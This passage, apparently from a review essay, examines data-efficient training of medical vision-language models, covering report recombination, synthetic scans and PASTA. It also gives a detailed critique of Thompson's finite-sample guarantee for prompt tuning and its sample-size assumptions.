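Both studies measured gains on common findings. The CT labels cover the 18 most frequent abnormalities in CT-RATE, and Windsor and colleagues left out one group of pleural disorders partly because it was very rare. Gains varied even among their 12 conditions. With all the pairs, the combined method raised accuracy from 76.9% to 81.0% for medical devices, but only from 60.5% to 60.7% for pneumonia.

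### Pairing images with other patients' reports

MedCLIP separates images from their reports and recombines them. With $n$ image-text pairs, $m$ further labelled images and $h$ further sentences, this gives

$$(n+m)\times(n+h)$$

possible combinations. Two pairs, three images and three sentences make 25. By the same count, a hospital with 200,000 pairs has 40 billion combinations, but still only 200,000 images.

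Most of those combinations don't match, so the method grades each one. A program lists the findings in each sentence and converts each image's labels into the same terms. The more findings a sentence and an image have in common, the more weight the sentence gets in the image's training target. The main benefit is probably that the model no longer learns to reject sentences that fit an image but come from another patient's report. The method can also use images that have labels but no reports.

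Wang and colleagues report that MedCLIP with 20,000 training examples beat GLoRIA, an earlier model trained on 191,000. The test used 1,000 CheXpert images, 200 for each of five diseases. MedCLIP's full version identified 59% of them correctly, compared with 43% for GLoRIA and 20% for the original CLIP, which did no better than guessing. However, MedCLIP had trained on CheXpert images labelled with the same diseases, and its best version used a newer type of image encoder than GLoRIA, so the result doesn't show that recombination can replace nine tenths of the data.

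### Synthetic scans

Most recent work on synthetic scans uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to form an image. Text or an outline can guide the process. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) presents ChexGen, which generates X-rays from the summaries of radiology reports. Each image takes its label from the text that produced it, so the label is wrong whenever the image doesn't show what the text describes.

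*RoentMod* (2025) uses a generator to modify X-rays, for example by adding a disease to a normal chest. This is meant to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts, such as treating one disease as evidence of another. The tests include MIMIC-CXR, which resembles the generator's training data. A gain on MIMIC-CXR could partly come from what the generator learned from that hospital's patients, so PadChest, which comes from a different hospital, is a fairer test.

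Unlike a rotated or cropped copy, a synthetic X-ray can carry information from patients the hospital never saw, if the generator trained on them. But *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) points out that most generators are designed to produce realistic images without controlling which findings appear, so they may add visual variety without adding new combinations of findings.

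*Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) describes adapting a diffusion model to a rare class with a few real images. On chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, adding synthetic images improved detection of the rare class. Moderate amounts helped most, while very large amounts added little or slightly lowered performance. A classifier whose positive examples were all synthetic did worse than one trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images.

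The most detailed evidence comes from *A synthetic data-enabled artificial intelligence system for pan-tumour CT screening and diagnosis* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes PASTA, a CT model for tumours and other lesions. The team trained PASTA on 30,000 synthetic scans, 2,000 for each of 15 types of lesion. Their generator inserts lesions into real scans of healthy organs. It sets each lesion's size, shape, density and other properties using rules based on 50 real cases per type and feedback from radiologists. A diffusion model then smooths out unnatural details. Radiologists who didn't know which scans were real gave the synthetic ones an average realism score of 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5, depending on the type of lesion.

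The team then trained PASTA further on real scans to detect cancer in images taken without contrast dye, using more than 300 cancer cases for each organ. The AUROC was 0.965 for liver cancer, 0.987 for pancreatic cancer and 0.964 for kidney cancer, compared with 0.759, 0.597 and 0.781 for the same network without the synthetic pretraining.

Part of this gain comes from the real scans beneath the synthetic lesions, in which PASTA also learned to outline organs. SuPreM, a rival model that had learned from outlines on 9,262 real scans, reached 0.855, 0.944 and 0.908, so real scans with outlines can account for much of the improvement. PASTA also had an advantage because its background scans came from the same hospital as the test patients. A fairer test would pretrain the same network on the same scans without the synthetic lesions.

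PASTA's advantage was largest when labelled scans were scarce. The next table shows how much the model's outline of a lesion overlapped the reference outline, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| Lesion | One labelled scan: PASTA | One labelled scan: best rival | All labelled scans: PASTA | All labelled scans: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung tumour | 0.529 | 0.302 | 0.708 | 0.689 |
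| Gallbladder cancer | 0.565 | 0.112 | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| Pancreatic tumour | 0.158 | 0.046 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| Oesophageal cancer | 0.577 | 0.319 | 0.683 | 0.646 |

PASTA's lead with one scan exaggerates its benefit. For gallbladder cancer, the standard method, nnUNet, scored 0.105 with 16 labelled scans and 0.644 with all 30, a much bigger jump than 14 extra scans could explain. The runs with few scans stopped after 2,000 training steps, while nnUNet's full run lasted 250,000, so much of PASTA's lead with few scans reflects faster training. With all 30 scans, its lead on gallbladder cancer was small enough to be due to chance.

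### Diseases a generator has hardly seen

PASTA needed only one labelled scan of gallbladder cancer to do fairly well, but its generator also used 50 real cases and the radiologists' rules. A hospital with a similar number of cases, such as the 46 training cases of the rare disease in the earlier example, could try the same approach if its radiologists can describe how the disease varies. The rules add new information because they draw on patients the radiologists have seen elsewhere. But if the rules are wrong or incomplete, the 2,000 synthetic cases will repeat the error. Lei and colleagues say that rare subtypes and unusual forms of disease need further testing on real scans.

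*One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) generates images of a rare disease from a single real one, together with endoscopy images and reports of common diseases. The method reportedly improved classifiers at low false-alarm rates. From common diseases, the generator can learn how lighting, camera angle and surrounding tissue vary. It can then place the rare lesion in many such settings, which helps a classifier recognise it under different conditions. But one picture can't show how the disease looks at an earlier stage or in another patient, so the generator has to extrapolate from other diseases. Checking whether it does so correctly requires more real cases, which the hospital lacks.

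Real images from outside an archive can help with findings that are rare in it, even if those images don't show the disease. Pérez-García and colleagues trained RAD-DINO encoders from random weights and from DINOv2, a general encoder trained on web images, and tested both on a Vietnamese collection. Starting from DINOv2 raised the AUPRC from 39.7 to 59.4 for pulmonary fibrosis and from 46.7 to 66.3 for tuberculosis, both of which appear in fewer than 1% of MIMIC-CXR's reports. For pleural effusion, which is common, the AUPRC rose only from 76.7 to 77.8.

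## What a finite-sample guarantee states

The evidence so far comes from training models and measuring how well they do. In December 2025, Thompson instead used mathematics to ask how many examples should be enough. His answer is a finite-sample guarantee, which states that results measured on a certain number of independent examples will probably be close to the true values for the whole population.

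### One classifier chosen in advance

Suppose a hospital has a finished classifier and wants to know its error rate, the share of all future patients it would misdiagnose. The hospital can only measure this rate on a sample of patients with known diagnoses, and chance will make the measured rate a little too high or too low. The difference between the measured rate and the true rate is the generalization gap.

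The hospital must first choose two numbers. The tolerance, ε, is the largest gap it will accept. The confidence, 1 − δ, is the probability that the gap stays within the tolerance. The remaining probability, δ, allows for an unlucky sample, since even thousands of randomly chosen patients could be unusually easy to diagnose.

If the hospital draws $n$ patients independently from the population, Hoeffding's inequality limits the risk of a large gap:

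$$P(\text{gap} > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \text{ patients are enough.}$$

At 95% confidence, the hospital needs 738 patients to know the error rate to within 5 percentage points, and 18,445 to know it to within one point. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer additional patients than increasing the precision. With a tolerance of 5 points, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence only about doubles the sample, to 1,521 patients.

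The formula doesn't include the size of the population. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates this with average height, where the sample needed depends on how much height varies, not on how many people there are. A random sample of 738 patients therefore gives the same guarantee for a whole country as for one town.

### Every cut-off at once

Hoeffding's inequality covers a single error rate, measured at a cut-off chosen in advance. Thompson starts from a stronger result, which Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1956. It concerns the whole distribution of one measurement, such as a test score. Let $F(x)$ be the share of the population with a value of at most $x$, and $F_n(x)$ the same share in a sample of $n$ people. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest difference between the two at any value of $x$:

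$$P\left(\max_x |F_n(x) - F(x)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

In a follow-up paper from April 2026, Thompson explains this with growth charts, which doctors use to see whether a child's height is normal for their age. A similar chart for a brain measurement might mark the lowest 5% of healthy people as unusual. He asks how much that cut-off would change if the chart were based on 10 million people instead of 1,000. The inequality gives an answer at 95% confidence:

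| People in the sample | Largest error anywhere | Share of the population actually below the "lowest 5%" line |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.096 | 0% to 14.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.7% to 9.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| 10 million | 0.0004 | 4.96% to 5.04% |

The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

The same inequality applies to a classifier's scores. With 200 patients who have a disease, a hospital can estimate the classifier's sensitivity to within 9.6 percentage points at every possible cut-off. The guarantee therefore still holds if the hospital picks a cut-off after looking at the results.

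The limit on the right of the formula is the same as Hoeffding's, so covering every cut-off needs no extra patients. This is possible because neighbouring cut-offs give nearly the same results. For example, the results for cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.51 differ only for patients who score between the two. Thompson's proof uses a similar idea for prompts.

### Choosing the best of many classifiers

A new prompt, unlike a new cut-off, can change every patient's score and reorder the patients. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers one set of scores, so its guarantee doesn't hold when a hospital tries many prompts and keeps the best.

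Suppose the hospital tries 1,000 prompts on 100 patients, and every prompt is no better than tossing a coin for each patient. A typical prompt gets about 50 patients right, but the luckiest will probably get about 66 right. Its measured accuracy is about 16 points too high, only because the hospital used the same patients to choose the prompt and to measure its accuracy.

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the field, describes an extreme case in which a classifier memorises the right answer for every training example and gives one fixed answer to everything else. It makes no errors on the sample but gets half of all new cases wrong. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't rule this out, because it holds only for a classifier chosen without looking at the data.

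If the hospital lists its $m$ candidates beforehand, the solution is simple. Each has a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ of a gap above ε, so the probability that at least one of them does is at most $m$ times that. This step is the union bound, and it gives a sample size of

$$n = \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, 738 patients are enough for one classifier, 2,120 for a thousand and 3,501 for a million. The required number of patients grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers, so having a thousand times as many classifiers adds only about 1,380 patients.

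Akinwande and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to explain why searching for good CLIP prompts rarely overfits. Prompts consist of words, so there are only finitely many of a given length. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word prompts for a disease. If the prompt for "no disease" stays fixed, the formula requires only about 11,600 patients for the guarantee to hold for all of them. The team's own bounds refine this by using a language model to estimate how likely each wording is, so natural wordings need fewer examples than random strings of words.

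Uniform convergence means that the measured values are close to the true ones for every classifier in a family at once. In symbols, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\max_{f} \left|\text{measured error}(f) - \text{true error}(f)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, stresses that such a statement stays valid after someone has used the data to choose a classifier. The statement also implies that the classifier with the lowest measured error has a true error at most 2ε above that of the best one in the family, because each of the two measured errors may be off by up to ε. The chosen classifier may still be poor if every classifier in the family is.

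A family of classifiers has the Glivenko–Cantelli property if, for any tolerance and confidence level, some sample size is large enough that, with that confidence, every classifier's error on the sample is within the tolerance of its true error. The smallest such size is the sample complexity. The family of all possible classifiers lacks the property because, for every sample, it includes a classifier that memorises that sample. A guarantee therefore requires a restricted family, and Thompson's task is to find a useful one.

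### Thompson's proof

Thompson's family consists of the classifiers obtained by changing the prompt embeddings of a CLIP-style model. The image encoder stays fixed, and each disease's score is still the cosine between the image and prompt embeddings times CLIP's multiplier. Each of the $n$ examples is an image with its correct diagnosis.

An embedding can vary continuously, so the family is infinite and the union bound doesn't apply directly. But nearby embeddings give almost the same classifier. Moving a prompt's embedding by 0.001 changes its cosine with any image by at most 0.001. With a multiplier of 100, the score changes by at most 0.1, and with two possible answers the probability changes by at most 2.5 percentage points.

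The Lipschitz constant, $L$, is a limit on how fast an output can change as the prompts move. If $f_\theta(x,y)$ measures how well the classifier with prompts θ does on image $x$ with diagnosis $y$, the condition is

$$|f_\theta(x,y) - f_{\theta'}(x,y)| \le L \cdot \text{distance}(\theta, \theta').$$

For the probability in this example, $L$ is 25. At CLIP's starting temperature, where the multiplier is about 14, it is only 3.6.

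An ordinary error rate doesn't meet this condition, because a tiny change in the prompt can push a patient across the cut-off and turn a right answer into a wrong one. Thompson therefore uses smoother measures, such as cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome). Calibration measures that sort predictions into bins also jump at the bin edges, so he suggests smoothing the edges or analysing only predictions away from them.

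The next step replaces the infinite family with a finite one. Small overlapping balls cover the space of prompts, so that every possible prompt lies in at least one. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) defines the covering number as the smallest number of balls of a given radius that can do this. It grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Dividing a line into pieces a tenth of its length gives 10 pieces, dividing a square into squares of that width gives 100, dividing a cube in the same way gives 1,000, and in $d$ dimensions the number is $10^d$.

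The union bound applies to the centres of the balls because there are finitely many. Suppose the sample is large enough to keep the gap at every centre below ε/2, and each ball has radius ε/(4L). Any other prompt is within ε/(4L) of a centre, so moving to that centre changes the measured and true values by at most ε/4 each. The gap at that prompt is therefore at most ε. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), another textbook, extends its bound from the centres of balls to a whole family in the same way.

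If $K(\rho)$ is the number of balls of radius ρ, the sample is large enough when

$$n \ge \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln K(\varepsilon/L) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

This is the earlier formula with the number of balls in place of the number of candidates. The constant $c$ absorbs factors such as the 4 in the radius, and Thompson doesn't give its value.

### The result for several diseases

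CLIP embeddings often have 512 numbers, and covering all the directions in such a large space would take an enormous number of balls. Thompson assumes that disease descriptions vary in only $d$ directions, far fewer than the length of the embedding. This is the effective dimension. For $N$ diseases there are $N$ prompts, each of which can move in $d$ directions, so the number of balls is roughly $(1/\rho)^{Nd}$. Putting this into the formula gives his main result:

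$$n \ge c\left[\frac{Nd}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{L}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right].$$

(One line of the paper lets each prompt lie anywhere on the full sphere of embeddings, which would put the full dimension in place of $d$. The surrounding text makes clear that he means the smaller space.)

Halving the tolerance requires slightly more than four times as many examples. Doubling the number of diseases doubles the first term, which is usually much larger than the second. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% again requires relatively few extra examples, since ln(1/δ) only increases from 3.0 to 6.9. The number of parameters in the network doesn't appear in the formula, though Thompson notes that a model's size may affect $L$ and $d$.

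The result is a sufficient condition, so fewer examples may be enough in practice. The argument also extends to models that compare many pieces of an image with many words, provided their internal values stay within fixed limits.

### Measuring the effective dimension

Real embeddings rarely vary in exactly $d$ directions and stay constant in all the others. Usually they vary a lot in a few directions and a little in many more. Thompson's second version of the theorem allows for this by using the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue, $\lambda_i$, is the variance of the embeddings in one direction, so its square root is their typical spread in that direction. The sample size becomes

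$$n \ge \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\sum_i \ln\left(\frac{L\sqrt{\lambda_i}}{\varepsilon}\right)_+ + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where the plus sign means that negative terms count as zero. A direction matters only if the spread is larger than the radius of the balls, ε/L. For $N$ diseases, the sum is $N$ times as large.

Suppose the embeddings have a noticeable spread in only four directions:

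| Spread in this direction | Contribution with radius 0.01 | Contribution with radius 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Total | 6.9 | 15.2 |

With the larger radius, only three directions count toward the effective dimension. A smaller tolerance or a larger $L$ shrinks the radius, so the fourth direction counts too. The effective dimension in this version therefore depends on the desired precision.

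Other definitions of effective dimension give different numbers for the same embeddings. Thompson's follow-up paper divides the total variance by the largest eigenvalue, which gives 1.04 in this example. Another common measure, the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variance, gives 1. Anyone who puts a published effective dimension into the theorem should first check how it was defined.

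The December paper gives no measured value for $d$. *Anchoring the Eigengap* (Dhinagar, Chhatbar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from a group that includes Thompson, reports some, using the 95% definition. The group trained image-text models on 3,654 brain MRI scans from people with Alzheimer's disease, people with stroke and healthy controls. With all the data, the embeddings had an effective dimension of 3 with one type of image encoder and 4.5 with another. The captions contained little more than age, sex and diagnosis, which probably helped keep these numbers low.

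When the team used only 5% of the scans, the effective dimension with the first encoder rose from 3 to 122, while the average AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.521. The extra directions were mostly noise. Only five of them reliably helped to identify stroke, and one helped to identify Alzheimer's disease. With the other encoder, the effective dimension stayed at 4.5, though AUROC fell slightly further, from 0.936 to 0.528. So a hospital with little data can't rely on the effective dimension it measures from its own embeddings.

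Thompson also offers a rougher rule:

$$n \sim \frac{L^2 d}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The argument uses an analogy with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, where the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If a model's output depends on $d$ hidden quantities instead of one, he expects the error to shrink like $\sqrt{d/n}$. He calls the argument heuristic and says it shows how the sample size scales but doesn't give a sharp limit.

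The rule changes the theorem as well as shortening it. It omits the number of diseases and squares $L$, which the theorem has inside a logarithm. If $L$ rises from 10 to 100, the rule requires 100 times as many examples, but the first term of the theorem rises by only 43% with a tolerance of 0.05.

### Why related diseases should need fewer examples

A traditional classifier has a separate label for each disease, 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't. These labels don't show that pneumonia is more like bronchitis than like a broken rib. Thompson argues that such a classifier has to learn each disease largely from its own cases, so the data it needs grow with the number of diseases.

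A text encoder places related descriptions close together, and many diseases share visible signs. Heart failure, for example, often enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect around the lungs. A model that already recognises both signs has less to learn about heart failure. The label-trained classifier in the earlier COVID-19 test worked this way.

The theorem requires fewer examples because it uses $d$ in place of the full length of the embedding. If prompts vary in only 10 of the 512 possible directions, the first term contains $10N$ instead of $512N$ and is about 51 times smaller. The number of diseases still multiplies the result, so a model for 100 diseases needs about ten times as many examples as a model for 10.

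In his follow-up paper, Thompson estimates that if $D$ diseases differ from normal in only $r$ shared directions, a joint model needs about $r/D$ as many examples as separate models. For twenty diseases with four shared directions, the joint model would need a fifth of the data. He describes this as the ideal case, in which the effects of the diseases are strongly aligned.

He cites work by ENIGMA, an international brain imaging consortium, as evidence that diseases share such directions. ENIGMA found that a few patterns can often summarise how the thickness of the brain's outer layer differs across several psychiatric and developmental disorders. This supports the idea that diseases overlap in the body, but it is less direct evidence about the embeddings of their descriptions, which the theorem depends on.

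### What Thompson concludes

Thompson concludes that uniform convergence is possible with 100,000 to 200,000 image-text pairs "under appropriate structural assumptions", and that this is a reason to train medical vision-language models now. He notes that augmentation can enlarge such datasets. He sees the result as support for models that choose between many diagnoses and for related tasks, such as generating one type of scan from another. He also thinks it helps explain why these models do well with far fewer examples than their parameter counts would suggest.

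The range of 100,000 to 200,000 describes how much data researchers have. It wasn't calculated from the formula, which can't produce a definite number without a value for the constant. The paper also doesn't work through an example with particular values of $N$, $d$, $L$ and ε.

Thompson's guarantee covers only the classifiers that come from varying prompts within a small space of meanings. He doesn't claim that vision-language models in general have the Glivenko–Cantelli property. The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same population as future patients. He leaves uneven sampling for later work, and expects the guarantee to weaken when a model is used on patients or with equipment unlike those in its data.

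## Whether the guarantee justifies training on hospital data

Thompson presents his theorem as a reason to train medical vision-language models on the 100,000 to 200,000 image-text pairs that researchers often have. The step from the theorem to that advice rests on seven premises:

1. The image encoder stays fixed.
2. Every example has a correct disease label.
3. The examples are independent.
4. Disease descriptions vary in only a few directions.
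5. The constants in the formula are moderate.
6. A small generalization gap means a good classifier.
7. A uniform guarantee covers every kind of patient.

### 1. The image encoder stays fixed

The theorem covers only the choice of prompts for a finished encoder, not the millions of weights that training adjusts.

The theorem would also hold for an image encoder with random weights. No prompt would turn such an encoder into a useful classifier, but a large enough sample would still give an accurate estimate of how badly each prompt performed. The theorem therefore can't show that a hospital has enough pairs to train a good encoder.

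The condition also limits which examples a hospital may use. Akinwande and colleagues, whose guarantees for prompts depend on the same condition, warn that a guarantee may fail if the encoder was trained on the examples later used to choose the prompts. The encoder could have memorised those examples, which would make the results look better than they are. A valid guarantee would then have to cover every encoder that training could have produced.

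A hospital can avoid this by training the encoder on data from half its patients and choosing prompts with data from the other half, which leaves 100,000 of its 200,000 pairs for the guarantee. It could also download an encoder and use all its pairs to choose prompts. Akinwande and colleagues couldn't rule out that CLIP had already seen their test images, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training data. But a downloaded encoder can't have been trained on a hospital's archive if the hospital has never shared it.

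### 2. Every example has a correct disease label

Each example in the theorem is an image paired with its correct diagnosis, but a hospital has images paired with reports. The hospital can use a language model to extract diagnosis labels from the reports for only a few dollars. The guarantee then covers agreement with the extracted labels, some of which are wrong.

Suppose a classifier disagrees with the extracted labels on 10% of the sample, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and 5% of the labels are wrong. In the whole population, the classifier disagrees with labels extracted the same way on 5% to 15% of X-rays, so its true error rate could be from 0% to 20%. More reports would narrow the 5% to 15% range but wouldn't correct the labels.

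Missing statements are harder to deal with. In CheXpert Plus, the labelling software marked pneumonia as definitely present or absent in the reports for only 4% of the images. These images aren't a random sample, because radiologists are more likely to mention pneumonia when they have some reason to suspect it. A guarantee based on them would cover only similar patients. Counting every unmentioned disease as absent keeps the whole archive in use but produces more wrong labels.

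The hospital can't avoid labels by applying the theorem to the contrastive loss. Thompson's proof averages a quantity that depends on a single example, but the contrastive loss of a pair also depends on the other pairs in its batch.

### 3. The examples are independent

Two X-rays of the same patient aren't independent, and neither are an X-ray and its rotated copy. The simplest remedy is to average the results for each patient and count patients instead of images. The hospital then doesn't need to estimate how similar the repeat X-rays are, but averaging reduces the earlier archive of 200,000 X-rays to about 58,000 examples.

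The problem is worse in pathology, where one tissue slide can supply many images. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) measures how strongly the embeddings of six models separate slides and diseases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores are 0.60 to 0.76 for slides but 0.12 to 0.21 for diseases. Thousands of images from a few slides therefore provide much less information than the same number from different patients.

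Counting patients doesn't remove every kind of dependence, because patients may share a scanner, a radiologist or an outbreak of flu. Dhinagar and colleagues, including Thompson, also assume in their later theory that examples are independent. They say it is vital to extend the theory beyond this assumption, because clinical data come from many sites.

### 4. Disease descriptions vary in only a few directions

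Thompson writes that measurements support a small effective dimension, but he cites none. Later work on chest CT supplies some. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck*, counted the directions needed to explain 90% of the variance in image embeddings:

| Model and images | Length of embedding | Directions for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, everyday photographs | 512 | 243 |
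| CT-CLIP, chest CT, output averaged over the scan | 512 | 2 |
| CT-CLIP, chest CT, largest output in the scan | 512 | About 110 |
| ViSD-Boost, lungs on chest CT | 256 | 9 |
| FVLM, heart on chest CT | 256 | 4 |

Medical embeddings can thus be far more concentrated than those of ordinary photographs. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because chest scans look so alike that very few directions are enough to tell most of them apart. In the pathology comparison, image-text models also appear to have lower-dimensional embeddings than image-only models, which gives Thompson's view some support.

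However, the directions with the most variance may have little to do with disease. A linear probe on CT-CLIP's top two directions reached an average AUROC of only 0.552, while a probe on the half of the directions with the least variance reached 0.746. Ignoring the low-variance directions would therefore discard most of the diagnostic information.

Liang and colleagues regard the low dimension as a defect. One or two directions may be enough to detect fluid around the lungs, but they can't also record its side, its severity and whatever else is wrong. The team used CT embeddings, including CT-CLIP's, as input for a language model that writes reports. When they replaced that model with one almost nine times as large, the F1 score for findings fell from 0.455 to 0.405. The embeddings probably limited the system's performance. A low dimension may reduce the number of examples the theorem requires,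 but also limit what the model can diagnose.

Counting directions by their share of the variance can also badly understate the dimension that matters in the theorem. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a Lipschitz constant of 100, the balls in the proof have a radius of about 0.0005, and any direction with a larger spread counts. Suppose embeddings of 512 numbers have a total variance of 0.1, with 90% in two directions, 5% in the next two and the rest spread evenly over the other 508. The spread in each of those 508 directions is about 0.003, so they all count. If the unknown constant $c$ is 1, the eigenvalue version of the theorem requires about 5.3 million examples for 14 findings, whereas counting only the four main directions would give 171,000.

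These measurements are also of images, but the theorem depends on the dimension of the prompts. Text embeddings may preserve more distinctions than image embeddings. When Liang and colleagues searched for cases with similar lung findings, the overlap in findings was 0.563 with text embeddings and 0.351 with image embeddings.

A hospital can avoid the uncertainty by choosing the dimension itself. It could embed a few thousand disease terms, keep the ten directions in which they vary most, and search for prompts only within those. This fixes the dimension at 10 without using patient data. The best prompt may lie outside those directions, but the hospital would see the effect as a higher measured error.

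Low dimension helps this much only because the classifiers are simple. Thompson extends his claim to "more general smooth decision functions" of the embedding, which is too optimistic. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, review the standard result for learning an unknown function of $d$ variables that has $s$ bounded derivatives. The error shrinks like

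$$n^{-s/(2s+d)}.$$

For a function with ten dimensions and one derivative, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many examples, compared with about four times for Thompson's prompts. With 30 dimensions, the function would need 15 derivatives for the error to shrink even as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, a requirement Schulte and colleagues consider unreasonable.

### 5. The constants in the formula are moderate

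Thompson doesn't give the value of $c$, so any sample size from his formula involves a guess. The next table assumes $c = 1$, 14 findings, $L = 100$ and 95% confidence. The dimensions of 3 and 122 come from Dhinagar and colleagues, who measured them in brain scan embeddings with all their data and with 5% of it, respectively.

| Effective dimension | Examples for a tolerance of 0.10 | Examples for a tolerance of 0.05 |
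|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29,000 | 129,000 |
| 10 | 97,000 | 427,000 |
| 122 | 1.2 million | 5.2 million |
| 512 | 5.0 million | 22 million |

With ten dimensions, 100,000 independent examples give a tolerance of about 0.10, and 200,000 give about 0.07. If the 200,000 images come from 58,000 patients, the tolerance is about 0.13.

These tolerances are wide for medicine. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients. A model that ignores the X-ray and always answers "10%" has a Brier score of 0.09, while a perfect model scores 0. The scores differ by less than 0.10, so a guarantee with that tolerance can't distinguish the two models.

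The true constant for this proof is probably larger than 1. For a measure between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score, the proof's steps and the standard upper bound of $(3/\rho)^d$ balls per prompt give about 264,000 examples for a tolerance of 0.10 and 1.1 million for 0.05 in ten dimensions. These are roughly 2.7 times the figures in the table. The constant could be much larger for cross-entropy. With a multiplier of 100, the loss on one confidently wrong answer could in principle reach about 200, and the sample size in Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the range of the loss.

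Thompson's shorter rule, $n \sim L^2d/\varepsilon^2$, is even less certain. With ten dimensions and a tolerance of 0.05, it gives 4,000 examples if $L$ is 1 and 40 million if $L$ is 100. The 4,000 figure isn't realistic for CLIP, because an $L$ of 1 would require a multiplier of about 4, which would lower the probability of an effusion in the earlier two-prompt example from 98% to 54%.

The best defence of the theorem is that its sample sizes are enough but not always necessary, because the gap between training and test error is usually much smaller than such bounds allow. Akinwande and colleagues used an automatic search to find prompts for classifying CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. With these prompts, the model misclassified 14.2% of the training images and 18.0% of the test images, a gap of 3.8 percentage points, whereas a simple uniform bound allowed a gap of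 33 points. A hospital with fewer examples than the formula requires may therefore still get reliable results, but it can't use the formula to prove that they are reliable.

### 6. A small generalization gap means a good classifier

A classifier can have the same high error rate on the sample and in the population. Akinwande and colleagues tested one set of handwritten prompts on pictures of office and household objects. The classifier mislabeled 92.6% of the training images and 92.8% of the test images, a gap of 0.2 points. They then used a search to find better prompts for the same encoder, which cut the test error to 11.5% but widened the gap to 4.5 points.

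A hospital would notice an error rate of 93%. If it measures a low error and the gap between measured and true error is small, the true error is low too. This justifies using a classifier after someone has measured its error, but it doesn't predict that a model trained on 100,000 pairs will have a low error.

Thompson expects text to reduce the number of examples a model needs, because related diseases overlap, but his own group's later experiment points the other way. In their brain MRI study, Dhinagar and colleagues also trained image encoders directly on diagnosis labels, without captions. The table compares the average AUROC of the two approaches:

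| Training scans | DCFormer with captions | DCFormer with labels only | CNN with captions | CNN with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 180 | 0.521 | 0.865 | 0.528 | 0.774 |
| About 1,800 | 0.829 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| 3,654 | 0.917 | 0.947 | 0.936 | 0.929 |

With about 180 scans, the caption-trained models were barely better than guessing, while the label-trained models were already fairly accurate. The CNN did slightly better with captions than with labels only when it was trained on all the scans. DCFormer did better with labels at every dataset size.

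This is a small, imperfect test of Thompson's idea. It covered only two diseases, Alzheimer's and stroke, so the descriptions had little chance to share information. A model for fifty related lung diseases might benefit more. The group also didn't use a pretrained image encoder, and pretraining would probably have raised the scores. Still, this is the closest the group has come to testing its theory on a small clinical dataset, and the model needed more scans when text was added.

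### 7. A uniform guarantee covers every kind of patient

Thompson's theorem limits the largest gap over all prompts, but the error for each prompt is an average over all patients. The theorem therefore does not guarantee what Thompson says "uniformly" means, that "no subgroup, image type, or disease category exhibits systematically larger errors".

Suppose a classifier is wrong for 50% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of the population, and for 5% of the rest. Its overall error is 7.25%. The theorem guarantees that a large sample will give a close estimate of this average error, and of the average error for every other prompt. All these estimates can be accurate while the classifier misclassifies half of the smaller group.

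The theorem can still help if the hospital applies it to each group separately. Thompson mentions that such a theory could cover subgroup-specific error functions. But each group would then need its own 97,000 examples for a tolerance of 0.10 with ten dimensions, under the assumptions of the earlier table.

### Guarantees for prompts made of words

If a hospital writes its prompts in words, it doesn't need to assume anything about effective dimension. It can count the possible prompts and apply the union bound, as Akinwande and colleagues did. For $N$ prompts of $k$ tokens each, chosen from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most

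$$\sqrt{\frac{kN\ln V + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This formula has no unknown constant and works for the ordinary error rate.

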